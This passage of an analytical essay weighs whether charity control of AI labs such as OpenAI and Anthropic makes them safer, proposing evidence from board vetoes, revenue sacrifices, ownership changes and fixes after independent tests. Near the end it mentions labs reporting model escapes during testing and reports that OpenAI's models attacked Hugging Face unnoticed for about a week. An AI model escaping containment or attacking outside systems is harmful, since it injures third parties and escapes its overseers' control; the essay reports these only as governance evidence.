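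After a year of dramatic news, her estimate has moved from 50% to 54%. The two figures in each row are close because labs of other kinds also had breaches and weakened their pledges, so such news was likely either way. She would also be wrong to treat the three items as fully independent, since OpenAI's breach may have made it more cautious about its next model.

Other evidence could change her estimate much more. Suppose the charity's committee blocked a valuable model against the written advice of the company's executives, and the block held. If she had given this a 20% chance assuming charitable control helps, and a 2% chance assuming it makes no difference, this event alone would raise her probability that charitable control helps from 50% to 91%.

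### Records that would separate the two views

Much of the better evidence probably exists already, but most of it is private. The table lists who holds it and which findings would weaken each side's case.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Would count against the case for non-profits | Would count against the case for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions that cost revenue | Labs' executives and finance staff | Ordinary companies give up as much money for the same reduction in risk | Charity-controlled labs regularly give up more |
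| Votes and vetoes by charity boards | The OpenAI Foundation; attorneys general can ask for it | The board never changes what managers plan to do | The board blocks a valuable model and the decision stands |
| Conduct before and after a conversion or share sale | Labs, and regulators who receive their reports | Precautions change no more than at labs whose owners stayed the same | Precautions weaken compared with those labs |
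| Changes after independent tests | Testers and the labs they test | Ordinary companies fix serious faults just as often | Charity-controlled labs fix more of the faults that customers do not notice |

These results would be evidence of how labs behave at the frontier, but they would not show whether a charity could have reached it without investors.

### Giving up revenue

The clearest public case of a lab giving up money is Anthropic, which no charity controls. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has a Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its charity's committee reviewed it.

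This comparison favours founders over charities only if the Pentagon offered both companies similar terms, and a public refusal can also help a company attract staff and customers. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", so its refusal does not show that it was cautious about all military work.

A fairer test would use every decision in which someone at a lab proposed a costly precaution. Suppose a charity-controlled lab accepts 7 out of 10 proposed delays, each costing about $100 million, and an ordinary company accepts 4 out of 10. If both were equally likely to accept a delay, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time. If they accepted 28 and 16 out of 40, the figure would be less than 1%. There are many more decisions than labs, so counting decisions gives a larger sample. But the test still compares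 only two organisations, and one unusually cautious chief executive could account for the whole difference.

Documents written for investors are a poor substitute for these records. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the 318 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, but a company can repeat a phrase without changing what it does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Such a document would be useful if it listed the precautions a company had rejected because of their cost.

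### What a board's record would have to contain

The public knows about the two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested because Kolter mentioned them in court. To judge what the committee adds, outsiders would need to know what the managers wanted before each review, what the committee decided and what the company then did. Seeing the contract that defines the committee's approval right would also help. Not For Private Gain notes that nothing is public about the content of the attorneys general's meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

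Votes alone could be misleading. Suppose the managers propose 20 releases over several years and the committee approves them all. The committee may have approved whatever it was given, or the managers may have dropped four riskier plans because they expected a refusal, in which case the committee changed four decisions without voting against anything. Early drafts and emails could show which happened, and a court can order a company to hand them over.

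A comparison also needs similar records from ordinary companies. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. If Google's internal reviewers stopped risky models as often as OpenAI's committee does, charitable control would look less important.

### Before and after a change of ownership

Researchers compared hospitals before and after they became for-profit, and could do the same with labs. Suppose Anthropic spent an average of 60 days testing each new model before its November 2026 share sale and 45 days afterwards. If Google, whose ownership did not change, went from 50 days to 40 over the same period, the estimated effect of the sale would be

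(45 − 60) − (40 − 50) = −5 days

With these invented figures, ten of Anthropic's fifteen lost days would reflect an industry-wide trend. The comparison would fail if something else affected only one company, such as a breach that led it to test for longer.

Anthropic's share sale can show whether adding thousands of shareholders changes outcomes, but not whether non-profit status does, because the company already had investors and its founders kept control. Anthropic may have presented itself differently to attract the new shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its statements from that time are therefore a weak baseline, and testing records from 2025 would be better.

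OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is more relevant to the question, since it weakened the charity's control and removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI's grade in the index fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but both came after the restructuring, so the index cannot be used to tell what changed. A better comparison would start with the tests OpenAI ran on its models in 2024.

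A share sale by OpenAI may provide another chance to test whether non-profit status changes outcomes. The charity must give written approval before the company creates new shares with votes on directors or weakens the charity's special shares. If the sale involves either, the approvals would show what the charity agreed to give up, and later safety decisions would show whether that mattered.

### What labs do after someone finds a fault

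A tester that examines several labs can compare how they respond to similar weaknesses in their models. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute reports 40 serious weaknesses to each of four labs and tests the models again after 90 days. The share of weaknesses each lab has fixed would be a better measure of its response than its promises. The embedded assessments that began at OpenAI in late 2026 cannot provide this comparison alone, because they cover only one developer.

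If critics of profit are right, charity-controlled labs and ordinary companies should differ mainly in how they handle faults that harm strangers and that customers never notice, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Those critics would have to explain any evidence that ordinary companies fix such faults just as quickly, but if only charity-controlled labs fixed them, it would be hard to maintain that market pressure is enough.

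Testers would need steady access for this, and they may not get it. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* in October 2026 that the UK institute had regained access, which implies it had lost some.

Governments may collect more of the data themselves. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a new American federal body, has told one of its members to set up ways of reporting AI incidents. The reports would have to state how many tests each lab ran, so that readers could compare rates. If one lab reports 80 escapes in a million test runs and another reports 5 in 20,000, the second has fewer escapes but about three times the rate. The reports would also have to state how closely each lab monitored its tests, because labs miss incidents. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took about a week to realise that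 its models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.
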